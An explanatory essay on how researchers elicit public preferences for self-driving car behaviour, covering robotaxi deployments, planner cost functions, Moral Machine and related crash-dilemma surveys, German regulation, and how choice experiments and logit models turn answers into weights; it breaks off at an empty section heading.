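# What the public wants from self-driving cars: eliciting preferences, and why stated priorities conflict and are incomplete

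## What it means to ask the public how a car should drive

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle (AV), is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Companies, regulators and academic researchers have for years asked the public how AVs should behave, because engineering alone cannot settle many of a driver's decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to cross a painted line to get round an obstacle, and how long to hold up the traffic behind. Human drivers make these decisions one at a time, mostly without thinking about them. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that an AV's developers have to make them systematically, for every vehicle at once.

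Many trips now depend on the answers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week by its own count, reported in November (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). California is its largest market by far. State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars now carry passengers only on surface streets, because California barred them from its freeways on 11 November and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else.

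In China, the search company Baidu runs a rival service, Apollo Go. According to the third-quarter figures summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. The city count does not separate driverless service from testing. Apollo Go also carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai and is testing in London.

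London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September, does not yet count as an AV service in the sense used here, because a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The law requires this driver because the cars hold private-hire licences (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Britain opened a permit route for driverless services in May, but no one had used it by early September.

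### How an AV decides what to do

Suryana and colleagues described this case to their interviewees. A passenger is riding to work in an AV for an important meeting, and the car will arrive on time if it keeps its present speed. A cyclist ahead is going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

Most AV software handles a scene like this in stages. It first uses data from cameras, radar and usually lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to identify the cyclist, the lines and the empty lane, and to estimate where each is and how fast it is moving. It then predicts several things the cyclist might do in the next few seconds and estimates how likely each is. Finally the planner, the part that chooses the car's path and speed, generates possible manoeuvres, compares them and picks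 one. The cycle repeats several times a second. Some newer systems combine these stages in one large neural network, which still has to do the same jobs.

Value judgements enter mainly at the planning stage, and the plainest place to see them is the cost function, a formula that scores possible manoeuvres so that the planner can pick the best one. A very simple cost function might look like this:

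cost = (w₁ × injury risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × rules broken) + (w₄ × discomfort)

The planner calculates the cost of each manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Injury risk, delay, rule-breaking and discomfort are attributes, which are features of an outcome that people may care about. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much that attribute counts relative to the others.

An example with invented numbers shows what a weight does. Suppose the car travels at 30 miles an hour and the cyclist at 15, so each mile behind the bicycle adds two minutes to the trip. Suppose also that the designer sets a penalty of 1 point for each minute of delay and 5 points for crossing a double line, and ignore risk and discomfort. If the cyclist will turn off after a mile, following adds 2 points and crossing adds 5, so the car follows. If the cyclist will stay on the road for three miles,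 following adds 6 points, so the car crosses. The designer has decided, perhaps without putting it that way, that obeying this line is worth five minutes of a passenger's time. Real planning software plans only seconds ahead and includes many more terms, but any set of weights determines how much of one thing the car will give up for another.

A designer can also use hard limits, which remove options before any scoring starts. Under the rule "never cross a solid double line", the car can't overtake the bicycle, however far it has to follow and however much weight the designer gave to delay. Hard limits involve value judgements too, though they can look neutral because so many come from traffic law. Someone has to choose which laws to treat as absolute and where to set the limits that the law leaves vague, such as the gap between the car's mirror and the cyclist's elbow.

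Many developers now train a planner to imitate recordings of human driving. The planner learns from these examples how to trade delay against everything else, without anyone writing down a weight for delay. If the recorded drivers tended to squeeze past cyclists, the planner will tend to do the same. Developers make the value judgement when they choose whether to copy ordinary motorists, professional test drivers, or only trips that a reviewer rated highly. That judgement is harder to inspect than a number in a formula because no single line of code contains it. Developers can also combine the approaches, for example by training on human driving and then adding hard limits.

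Public input could in principle inform any of these. Survey answers can help set the weights, a citizens' panel can debate which limits should be absolute, and people can watch recorded drives and judge which ones a car should copy.

### What kind of preference, and about what

Researchers distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want or would choose in a hypothetical case, from revealed preferences, what their actual choices suggest they want. Economists have often trusted revealed preferences more, because actual choices have consequences for the people making them.

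Revealed preferences provide limited evidence about what people want from AVs. In London, for example, Uber may match a customer who asks for an ordinary ride with one of Wayve's cars at no extra cost, and the customer can accept or switch to a conventional car (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Accepting shows some willingness to get in but almost nothing about driving preferences, because the customer can't choose between a car that waits behind a cyclist and one that crosses the line to pass, and the cyclist has no choice at all. Researchers therefore rely heavily on what people say about how the car should drive.

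What people say depends on what the survey asked, and surveys about AVs often run three different questions together:

- Would you ride in an AV?
- Should AVs be allowed on the roads?
- How should an AV drive?

People's opinions of how self-driving cars drive may not match their willingness to ride in one or their views on whether the cars should be allowed. A nervous passenger may never want to ride in one and still be glad that a neighbour who cannot see well enough to drive has the option. A taxi driver may think the cars drive very well and want them banned. A question such as "Do you trust self-driving cars?" lets each respondent answer whichever of these three questions comes to mind, so the resulting percentage is hard to use and does not help an engineer decide how much weight the car's software should give each priority.

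Public bodies tend to need to decide first whether to allow AVs. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services under headings that include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and the emergency services, and it has a separate chapter on the taxi trade and its jobs. Some of these concerns, such as road danger, also apply to driving behaviour, but job losses do not, because changing how an AV drives won't save taxi drivers' jobs. The subject here is the last question on the list, how an AV should drive, and the other two come in only where they affect the answer.

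### Who the public is

"The public" in these studies is several groups of people who want different things from the same car.

Riders want to arrive on time without being thrown about. For some, having a ride at all matters more than its quality. Waymo's own post *From the road* (2026) quotes the head of a San Diego seniors' foundation calling transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults". Other drivers want the AV to be predictable and to keep moving. Pedestrians want it to stop for them and to make clear that it will. Cyclists want it to leave them space. Residents live with the traffic, the noise and cars blocking their driveways, whether or not they use the service. Police, fire and ambulance crews need the car to get out of their way and to turn back when someone waves it away from a closed road.

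In Suryana and colleagues' case of an AV behind a cyclist, these people would want different things. The passenger and the driver stuck behind the AV would like it to pass. Anyone about to come round the bend in the opposite lane would much rather it stayed behind the cyclist. The cyclist might prefer either, since a close pass is frightening but being followed closely for a mile is also unpleasant.

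It would be natural to give riders the largest say, as they are the ones paying. Hubbard's figures are a good reason to hesitate. From July to September, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. For nearly half the distance, then, everyone whom the driving affected was outside the car. A company that surveys only its customers will miss all of them, except in so far as its customers also walk and cycle. (They do, of course. The same person may want one thing from the back seat and another from the crossing, so it matters which position a question puts them in.)

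Experts cannot simply stand in for these groups either. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 AV specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The specialists put safety first quite consistently and were flexible about obeying the letter of the law when the situation seemed to justify it. We would have to ask cyclists and fire crews whether they would grant the same flexibility.

### Five ways of asking

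In a poll, a large sample of people answer the same short questions, such as whether AVs should always obey road markings. The answers can show how common an opinion is, but they are weak evidence of what people would give up for it, since respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

A crash dilemma is a survey question in which a collision is unavoidable and the respondent decides who is harmed, such as whether the car should hit a cyclist or swerve into an oncoming van. The best-known crash dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT. These questions can show whom people would spare, but they leave out nearly all of driving, where no fatal crash is imminent and the car must still make choices such as how fast to go.

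In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes vary. They might choose whether the car waits two minutes behind a cyclist or passes now at a slightly higher risk, then choose again with a five-minute wait, then with a different risk. With enough of these choices, a statistical model, commonly a logit model, can estimate how much weight people give each attribute, but only for the attributes the researcher included.

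Simulator and ride studies let people experience the manoeuvre. They can record reactions that people would not think to report on a form, such as reaching with a foot for a brake pedal that is not there. But their samples are usually small, and participants know that the experimenter will not let them come to harm.

Deliberative research brings members of the public together to learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. It can show which reasons people still find convincing after hearing the other side, and it lets participants raise points the organisers had not thought of. But the results do not show what the wider public thinks now, because people who have spent a weekend on the subject are no longer typical of the public.

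### Conflict and incompleteness

Even if someone uses all five methods well and produces a weighted list of what people want from an AV, the list can be flawed in two ways.

One problem is that goals on the list can conflict, so that no manoeuvre satisfies them all. A car behind a cyclist may have to cross the line to arrive on time, but wait to stay within the law. Even if everyone agrees that both goals matter, the car cannot meet both. Weights are meant to deal with such conflicts, and although people may dispute the weights, it is at least clear what they disagree about.

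The other is incompleteness, which means that the list or the ranking has gaps. A gap in the list is an unlisted value, something people care about that is missing from the designer's list. The formula above has no term for the cyclist's unease at being followed, so a planner using it incurs no penalty for following the cyclist for a mile. Suryana and colleagues sorted their experts' answers into thirteen categories of reasons, but their method could not rule out a fourteenth. Unlisted values often come to light when a car meets a strange situation on the road. Few people, for example, would think to list "stay off the fire crew's hose" until a car had parked on one. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep running into situations for which they have no script.

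A gap in the ranking is harder to spot. A respondent may have no answer when asked whether saving the passenger five minutes justifies crossing the line. This is easy to mistake for indifference, but a respondent who is indifferent between waiting and crossing will choose to cross once it saves an extra ten seconds, while one who cannot rank the two will still have no answer. Most questionnaires have no option for being unable to rank the choices, so these respondents tick a box anyway and the analyst records a preference they don't have.

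Asking more people helps with only some of this. Ten thousand more answers to the cyclist question would give a very precise estimate of the average weight people put on delay, but they would not measure the cyclist's unease if the questionnaire left it out.

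## Surveys about unavoidable crashes

The most famous surveys about AVs cover crashes in which someone is about to die, not everyday situations such as passing a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Their questions are based on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers compared several such cases to work out which moral differences matter. About ten years ago, psychologists replaced the trolley with a self-driving car and began counting how many people chose each option.

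### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and paid each person 25 cents.

In the first survey, 182 people considered an AV that had to kill either ten pedestrians or its one passenger. Of these, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how AVs should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger whatever happens to others) to 100 (keep deaths and injuries as low as possible). The median answer was 85, but their median guess at how manufacturers would program the cars was 70. The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a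 single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine a second person in the car with them, in some versions a family member. They judged the sacrifice less moral when a relative would die too, though the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale. They also rated how likely they would be to buy each type of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and the relative.

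The fourth survey found a similar split with a different method. Each of 267 people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, first by how moral each algorithm was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and then by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that killed the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for both morality and use in other people's cars, but 33 for buying.

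These answers describe a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off if all of them do so. Some invented numbers show how it works. Imagine a city of a million people who all ride and walk equally often, where ten times a year an AV must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians. A resident's yearly risk of dying this way depends on the resident's own car and on everyone else's:

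| | Other cars sacrifice the passenger | Other cars protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident's car sacrifices the passenger** | 10 in a million | 60 in a million |
| **Resident's car protects the passenger** | 0 | 50 in a million |

A protective car cuts its owner's risk by 10 in a million in either column. But if everybody buys one, each resident's risk is 50 in a million, five times what it would be if everybody bought the other kind.

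Governments often address social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as some do with childhood vaccination. Bonnefon and colleagues used their last two surveys to test whether people would accept such a requirement for AVs. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when the algorithm would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying an AV with and without such a law. The median rating was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

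The paper therefore concludes that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive. If AVs crash much less than human drivers, a law that deters buyers could cause more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars than it would prevent in the occasional unavoidable crash.

That conclusion depends on the drop from 59 to 21 being real, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and the respondents had just imagined one killing them, in some versions along with their child. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a public debate and might not last. People also now hail robotaxis for single trips rather than buying the cars, and it seems unlikely that many will study a robotaxi's crash policy first. And robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to protect.

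### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that opened to the public in June 2016. Two years later, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The Moral Machine is still by far the largest survey of its kind.

In each dilemma, an AV's brakes suddenly fail. The user sees two pictures, showing what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome they think is better. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

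The researchers varied nine factors. Six described the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of the six character factors and one entirely random. The software mixed the other three factors into all 13.

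To measure how much a factor matters, Awad and colleagues computed what statisticians call an average marginal component effect. For every dilemma they recorded a 1 for the group that the user spared and a 0 for the other. For age, the effect is then

effect = (share of younger groups spared) − (share of older groups spared)

taken over all the dilemmas that set young against old. Because the software assigned the other factors at random, the younger group was in the car's path about as often as the older one, and so on for the rest, so those influences cancel out in the average. (The random draws were not perfectly even. Passengers, for instance, cannot jaywalk. The researchers reweighted some answers and restricted some comparisons to allow for this.)

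The effect for age was 0.49, the difference between the shares of choices that spared the younger and the older group. One group always survives, so the two shares add up to 1, and users spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, meaning that users chose it 53% of the time.

These figures do not show how preferences are distributed among users. An effect of about 0.5 would appear if every user favoured the young three times in four, but also if half the users always spared the young and the other half chose at random. An engineer also cannot use 0.49 directly as a weight in a cost function, although other researchers have since built voting models on the same data.

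Users' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for the car staying on course. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters with an ordinary adult, users most often spared a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog.

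Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe; the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; and the Southern includes Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where users also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and users in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more. The results for smaller countries may be less reliable, because a country needed only 100 respondents to be included and the smallest sample had 101.

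Visitors chose to play the game, many because a friend had shared the link or their results. Of the 492,921 who filled in an optional demographic questionnaire, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the US population on gender, age, income and education, and the ranking hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who chose to play and demographically similar people who didn't.

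### When people may decline to choose

The Moral Machine doesn't let people answer that it shouldn't matter whether the potential victims are men or women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, thought this had distorted the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each country's population, and split them at random. One half had to choose which group AVs should kill, for example men to save women or women to save men. The other half could also answer that AVs should treat the two groups equally.

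The group forced to choose reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern, with 87.7% choosing to save women. In the group with the third option, 97.9% wanted men and women treated equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was this group's most common answer to every question about human characters and the car's behaviour except the one about saving many or few.

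In a reply that *Nature* printed alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team argued that a user who thought gender irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on something else, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done that, they argued, the gender effect would have been close to zero. This argument works better for the Moral Machine than for Bigman and Gray's forced group, whose questions varied one feature at a time and so gave respondents who wanted to treat people equally no other basis for choosing.

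The team also objected to the wording, because the first two options in the new survey mentioned killing and the third did not, which made it sound nicer. Bigman and Gray had tried to deal with this in a second study of 843 people, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. On half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. A narrow majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

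After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could also open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor ought to matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender, fitness and status was equal treatment. For status, this contradicted the same users' choices in the dilemmas. On age, the answers still clearly favoured the young.

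People prefer to save more lives whichever survey method is used. The preferences for women, the fit and the rich mostly disappear when people are given a way to reject them, so regulators should not treat them as public demands. Whether people want age to count remains in dispute. The slider users had just spent 13 rounds sorting people by type, and each slider started at a position estimated from their own earlier answers, which probably made them favour the young more. The wording of the rival survey pushed people the other way. Someone may also favour the child in a picture without wanting a rule that does the same, and their opinion of the rule is the one relevant to regulators.

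In the 2025 conference paper *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the Australian researcher Rafiee asked adults in Australia about six dilemmas that left out animals and comparisons by age, sex or status. Each dilemma came with a note on the law, for example that the pedestrians ahead were crossing illegally. Respondents could also leave the decision to what Rafiee calls an "objective decision system", which picks one of the justifiable outcomes at random.

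The random option came first in five of the six dilemmas. In the other, a pallet fell off a truck, and the car could kill its passenger, kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or badly injure a motorcyclist in full protective gear. Most respondents chose the injury. When Rafiee excluded votes for the random option, the remaining respondents tended to put the harm on whoever had caused the danger. For example, they protected one cyclist who had done nothing wrong over five jaywalkers. The Moral Machine's users generally cared more about numbers than about lawfulness, so the legal notes may have influenced respondents a good deal.

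This survey is weak evidence because Rafiee publishes neither the number of respondents nor the percentages. It is also unclear what respondents meant by choosing the most popular option, random choice. *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, a longer paper by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues on what appears to be the same survey, describes this option as a draw among all possible outcomes, without the condition that they be justifiable. Respondents could have chosen it because they think a lottery is fair, because they are indifferent, or because they cannot rank two deaths and prefer an option that doesn't require it. Despite its popularity, Rafiee's proposed policy keeps random choice as a last resort. In the first dilemma, the policy sends the car and its passenger off a cliff to spare a bystander, although most votes there went to random choice.

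### Rare crashes and certain deaths

Another common objection, that these crashes hardly ever happen, is weak as it stands. Himmelreich (2018), though otherwise sceptical of crash dilemmas, rejects it in *Never Mind the Trolley* because even rare events will occur over the long run, and the software will then do something whether or not anyone has thought about it. Awad and colleagues point out that nobody knows the rate even for human drivers, because drivers who die can't report that they faced a choice and those who survive may not have noticed one.

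Himmelreich suspects that such dilemmas rarely occur, because they require both an unavoidable collision and a car that can still steer towards one victim rather than another. A car that has suffered a general failure can't do that. If a working car is moving slowly when a pedestrian steps out, it has time to swerve, but the decision is much easier because hitting a wall would probably injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, there may be no time to do anything useful. The Moral Machine avoids this problem by assuming that the brakes fail completely while the steering works perfectly. That could happen, but it is a narrow basis for a theory of how cars should drive. Himmelreich presents the rarity of these dilemmas only as a worry, since it depends partly on engineering facts that a philosopher cannot settle.

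The dilemmas also assume certainty about whether the car will crash, who everybody is, and exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. A real planner works with estimates, such as a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a person and a 5% chance that a swerve would kill someone. A principle that looks obvious when the outcomes are certain may give bad guidance, or none, when they are only probable.

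A person's answer to the trolley problem can differ from their view of what AVs should do. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) accepts that one should divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five, but concludes that AVs should not swerve to avoid someone in their path unless they can do so without putting others at risk. There is some evidence that the public's answers also change when risks replace certain deaths. In an experiment that made this change, Krügel found people willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict between buyers and pedestrians may be milder than the 2015 surveys implied.

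Defenders of the dilemmas say that the artificiality is deliberate. The philosopher Patrick Lin has compared them to controlled experiments, which simplify a situation so that researchers can study one variable at a time. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for dismissing the dilemmas, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument", and argues that they are relevant. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, says that philosophers who write about self-driving cars still disagree about the value of the comparison with the trolley problem.

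Lin's defence supports using these cases in philosophy more than in surveys. A case where only the number of lives differs can help someone work out whether numbers matter morally. But although 76% of people would sacrifice a passenger to save ten pedestrians for certain, an engineer can't infer from this what the same people want when swerving has a one-in-twenty chance of killing someone and braking will probably be enough. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* makes the related argument that using such cases to validate decision-making software mistakes what thought experiments are for, though it allows that dilemmas have other legitimate uses in machine ethics. Himmelreich would rather study ordinary driving, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view.

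### Majorities, the law and the experts

Even if the surveys were flawless, it would not follow that cars should do what most people want. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made its users choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, and nobody would propose programming that bias into cars.

Awad and colleagues accept the principle and do not want policymakers to treat the data as the final word. They argue only that policymakers should know where the public stands, because people who find the rules repugnant may refuse to buy AVs or to tolerate them on the road. For example, a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain that choice when a car kills a child. This is a sensible use of a survey if the survey predicts how people would really react, but that is harder to establish.

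In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry issued rules for automated driving that only partly match the preferences of Moral Machine users. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as users did. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical and mental constitution. This rules out users' preferences for sparing women, the fit and the young, even though the preference for the young was one of the three strongest in the data set.

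The German position on numbers is more subtle. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice the few to save the many. But the full wording, quoted by Rafiee and colleagues, prohibits offsetting victims against one another, while allowing that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. One way to reconcile these sentences is to distinguish following a general policy from choosing victims. A car that always brakes hard in its own lane may reduce injuries overall without selecting anyone, whereas the rule seems to forbid a car from counting people and steering into the smaller group.

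Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this a legal requirement. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if every option endangers human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether the system may consider how many lives each option endangers. German reluctance to weigh lives against each other predates this law. In 2006 the country's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

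Rafiee and colleagues say that polls can help in developing crash algorithms but that experts should make the final decision, though not engineers or ethicists alone. But experts disagree too. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who design, test or regulate AVs or work in related fields. About half were in a Swiss group, and nearly all worked in Western countries. The interviewers presented two stories. In one, an AV rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can hit the boulder and kill its occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed the details, by adding people or putting someone on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the expert's mind.

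Thirteen experts kept their answers in both stories, eight changed both, and eight changed one. Eleven wavered, and six avoided answering. One of the six objected that the car "does not only have these two options", which is Himmelreich's complaint made from an engineer's point of view.

Their reasons also varied. Seventeen cited the number of lives at stake, though some did so for practical reasons, such as that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. Ten put the rules of the road first. Ten cited responsibility, and several of these would not let the car mount the pavement however many people were inside it, because they thought passengers had accepted the risk of travelling and pedestrians had not. Three would always protect the occupant. Five thought it mattered whether the potential victims were good people or valuable to society, but cameras are poorly suited to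 judging this, and the criterion is hard to reconcile with the German rules.

The interviewers deliberately pressed people and found many of them through personal referrals, so these counts can't be generalized to the profession. They do show that experts in building AVs disagree about whom the cars should hit. Several of Milford and colleagues' experts would not let the car leave its lane even to save lives, because they feared what a car allowed to break rules might do next. Suryana and colleagues' specialists, by contrast, were fairly relaxed about bending a traffic rule when the situation seemed to justify it.

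### Letting owners choose

If neither the public nor the experts can agree, car owners could make the decision themselves. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a dial that the user sets before a journey. At one end the car would favour other people, at the other it would favour its passengers, and in the middle it would treat everyone alike. The manufacturer would have to build the dial and make the car follow its setting, but the user would make the moral choice, as a human driver does now.

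Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for a single mandatory setting. If people could choose, they said, most would protect themselves, and everyone would then be in more danger than under a common rule that minimised harm. This is the trap shown in the table above. They concluded that a compulsory setting is in people's own interest, even though they might one day die because of it.

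The argument is good, but it depends on people sharing the risks fairly evenly. In the invented city, a resident who rides everywhere and never walks faces a risk of 10 in a million under the compulsory rule and none with a protective car. That person gets nothing in return for the added risk. The rule may still be right, since pedestrians did not agree to bear the risks of other people's journeys, but it would then have to be justified by fairness rather than self-interest. And if Bonnefon and colleagues are right about buyers, a compulsory setting could slow the spread of safer cars.

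An owner who sets the dial to protect passengers at a bystander's expense seems to do what the last part of Germany's Rule 9 forbids, and a setting that favoured the young would break the 2021 law. Selfish settings can also be bad for business. Milford and colleagues cite the public criticism of Mercedes-Benz after 2016 news reports that its AVs would put their occupants first. They also cite Sui's 2023 survey of 460 people. Respondents chose to protect themselves when they imagined being in the car, but to save the most lives when only pedestrians were in danger. They preferred a hybrid design that treated the two situations differently, and said they would buy one.

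Himmelreich describes a version of the dial for ordinary driving, in which someone late for a meeting pays for the car to push through traffic. People would use that setting far more often than one for fatal crashes, and everyone else on the road would notice. Robotaxi riders don't own the car, so the operator would have to either offer the dial in its app for each ride or set it for the whole fleet.

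## Turning answers into weights

An operator that picks one driving style for a whole fleet needs numerical weights for people's priorities, but asking people for the weights directly doesn't work well. Few people could say how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid crossing a solid double line. A choice experiment instead infers the weights from a series of easier choices. The method comes from economics and marketing, and *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) recommends it for studying trade-offs because it resembles the way people choose between products with different features.

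### From choices to weights

A researcher who wants to know how an AV should behave behind a cyclist starts by picking attributes and a few levels for each. The experiment might vary the delay (none, two minutes or five), the gap left for the cyclist (one, one and a half or two metres), whether the car crosses a solid line, and whether the ride is smooth or jerky. These levels combine into 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 outcomes, which make 630 pairs.

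Nobody will answer 630 questions, and larger experiments have far more possible questions. *Development of a discrete choice experiment*, a study of what nursing students want from an employer, used nine attributes with two or three levels each, which combine into 1,728 possible jobs. Researchers therefore ask about a small selection of the combinations, known as a fractional design. They usually choose it with software that searches for the questions whose answers will give the most precise estimates of the weights. A good design keeps the attributes from varying together. If every manoeuvre that crossed the line also saved five minutes, researchers could not tell whether people cared about the line or the time.

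Respondents then choose between two or more options in each question, and can often reject them all. Researchers commonly include a question in which one option is better in every respect, to catch people who are clicking at random.

Getting from choices to weights requires a theory of how people choose. The usual one, random utility theory, assumes that each option has some value, or utility, to the person choosing, and that the person picks the option with the most. The researcher can observe only part of what goes into that utility. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the example of choosing what to wear in the morning: an observer doesn't know all of a person's reasons and so can only give probabilities. In symbols,

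U(j) = V(j) + ε(j)

V(j) = β₁x₁(j) + β₂x₂(j) + … + βₙxₙ(j)

Here j is one of the options and U(j) is its utility. V(j) is the part of it that the researcher models, and ε(j) is everything else, which they treat as random. The x's are the option's n attributes, so x₁(j) might be the minutes of delay under option j. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as crossing the line, x is 1 or 0. Each β is the weight on one attribute, and it is negative if people dislike that attribute.

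The most common version, the multinomial logit model, also assumes that the ε's are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The probability that someone chooses option j from J options is then

P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(J))]

where exp(V) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the economist Daniel McFadden completed the theory in 1974 by proving that the formula holds only if the random part has this distribution. With two options, the probability depends only on the difference between their V's. If there is no difference, each option has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better option 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

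The researcher estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. With a single attribute, the weight can be calculated by hand. If 73 out of 100 people prefer a manoeuvre that stays in its lane to an otherwise identical one that crosses the line, the weight for crossing is −1, because an option with a lead of 1 is chosen 73% of the time. When several attributes vary at once, software searches for the weights that best fit all the answers.

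Suppose the result is −1 for crossing the line and −0.2 for each minute of delay. People would then consider one crossing as bad as five minutes of delay (1 ÷ 0.2), which is the exchange rate the designer in the first cyclist example made up. An engineer could reverse the signs and put these weights into a cost function.

However, only the ratio of the weights has a clear meaning. If the respondents had made the same trade-offs on average but answered more erratically, the model might have produced −0.5 and −0.1 instead. The overall size of the weights reflects how predictably people choose, but it is easy to mistake for how much they care.

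*Transportation Network Analysis* calls the independence assumption very strong. Suppose half of respondents would wait behind the cyclist and half would pass, and the researcher then adds a third option, passing two seconds later. Logit keeps the odds between waiting and the original pass at one to one, so it predicts that a third of respondents will choose each option. But about half would surely still wait, and the rest would split between two nearly identical ways of passing. Another model, probit, can account for this similarity but lacks logit's simple formula. The flaw matters more for forecasting people's choices than for driving, because a planner that takes the path with the highest V will take the same path no matter how many near-copies of the others it considers.

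### Weights from a Dutch university

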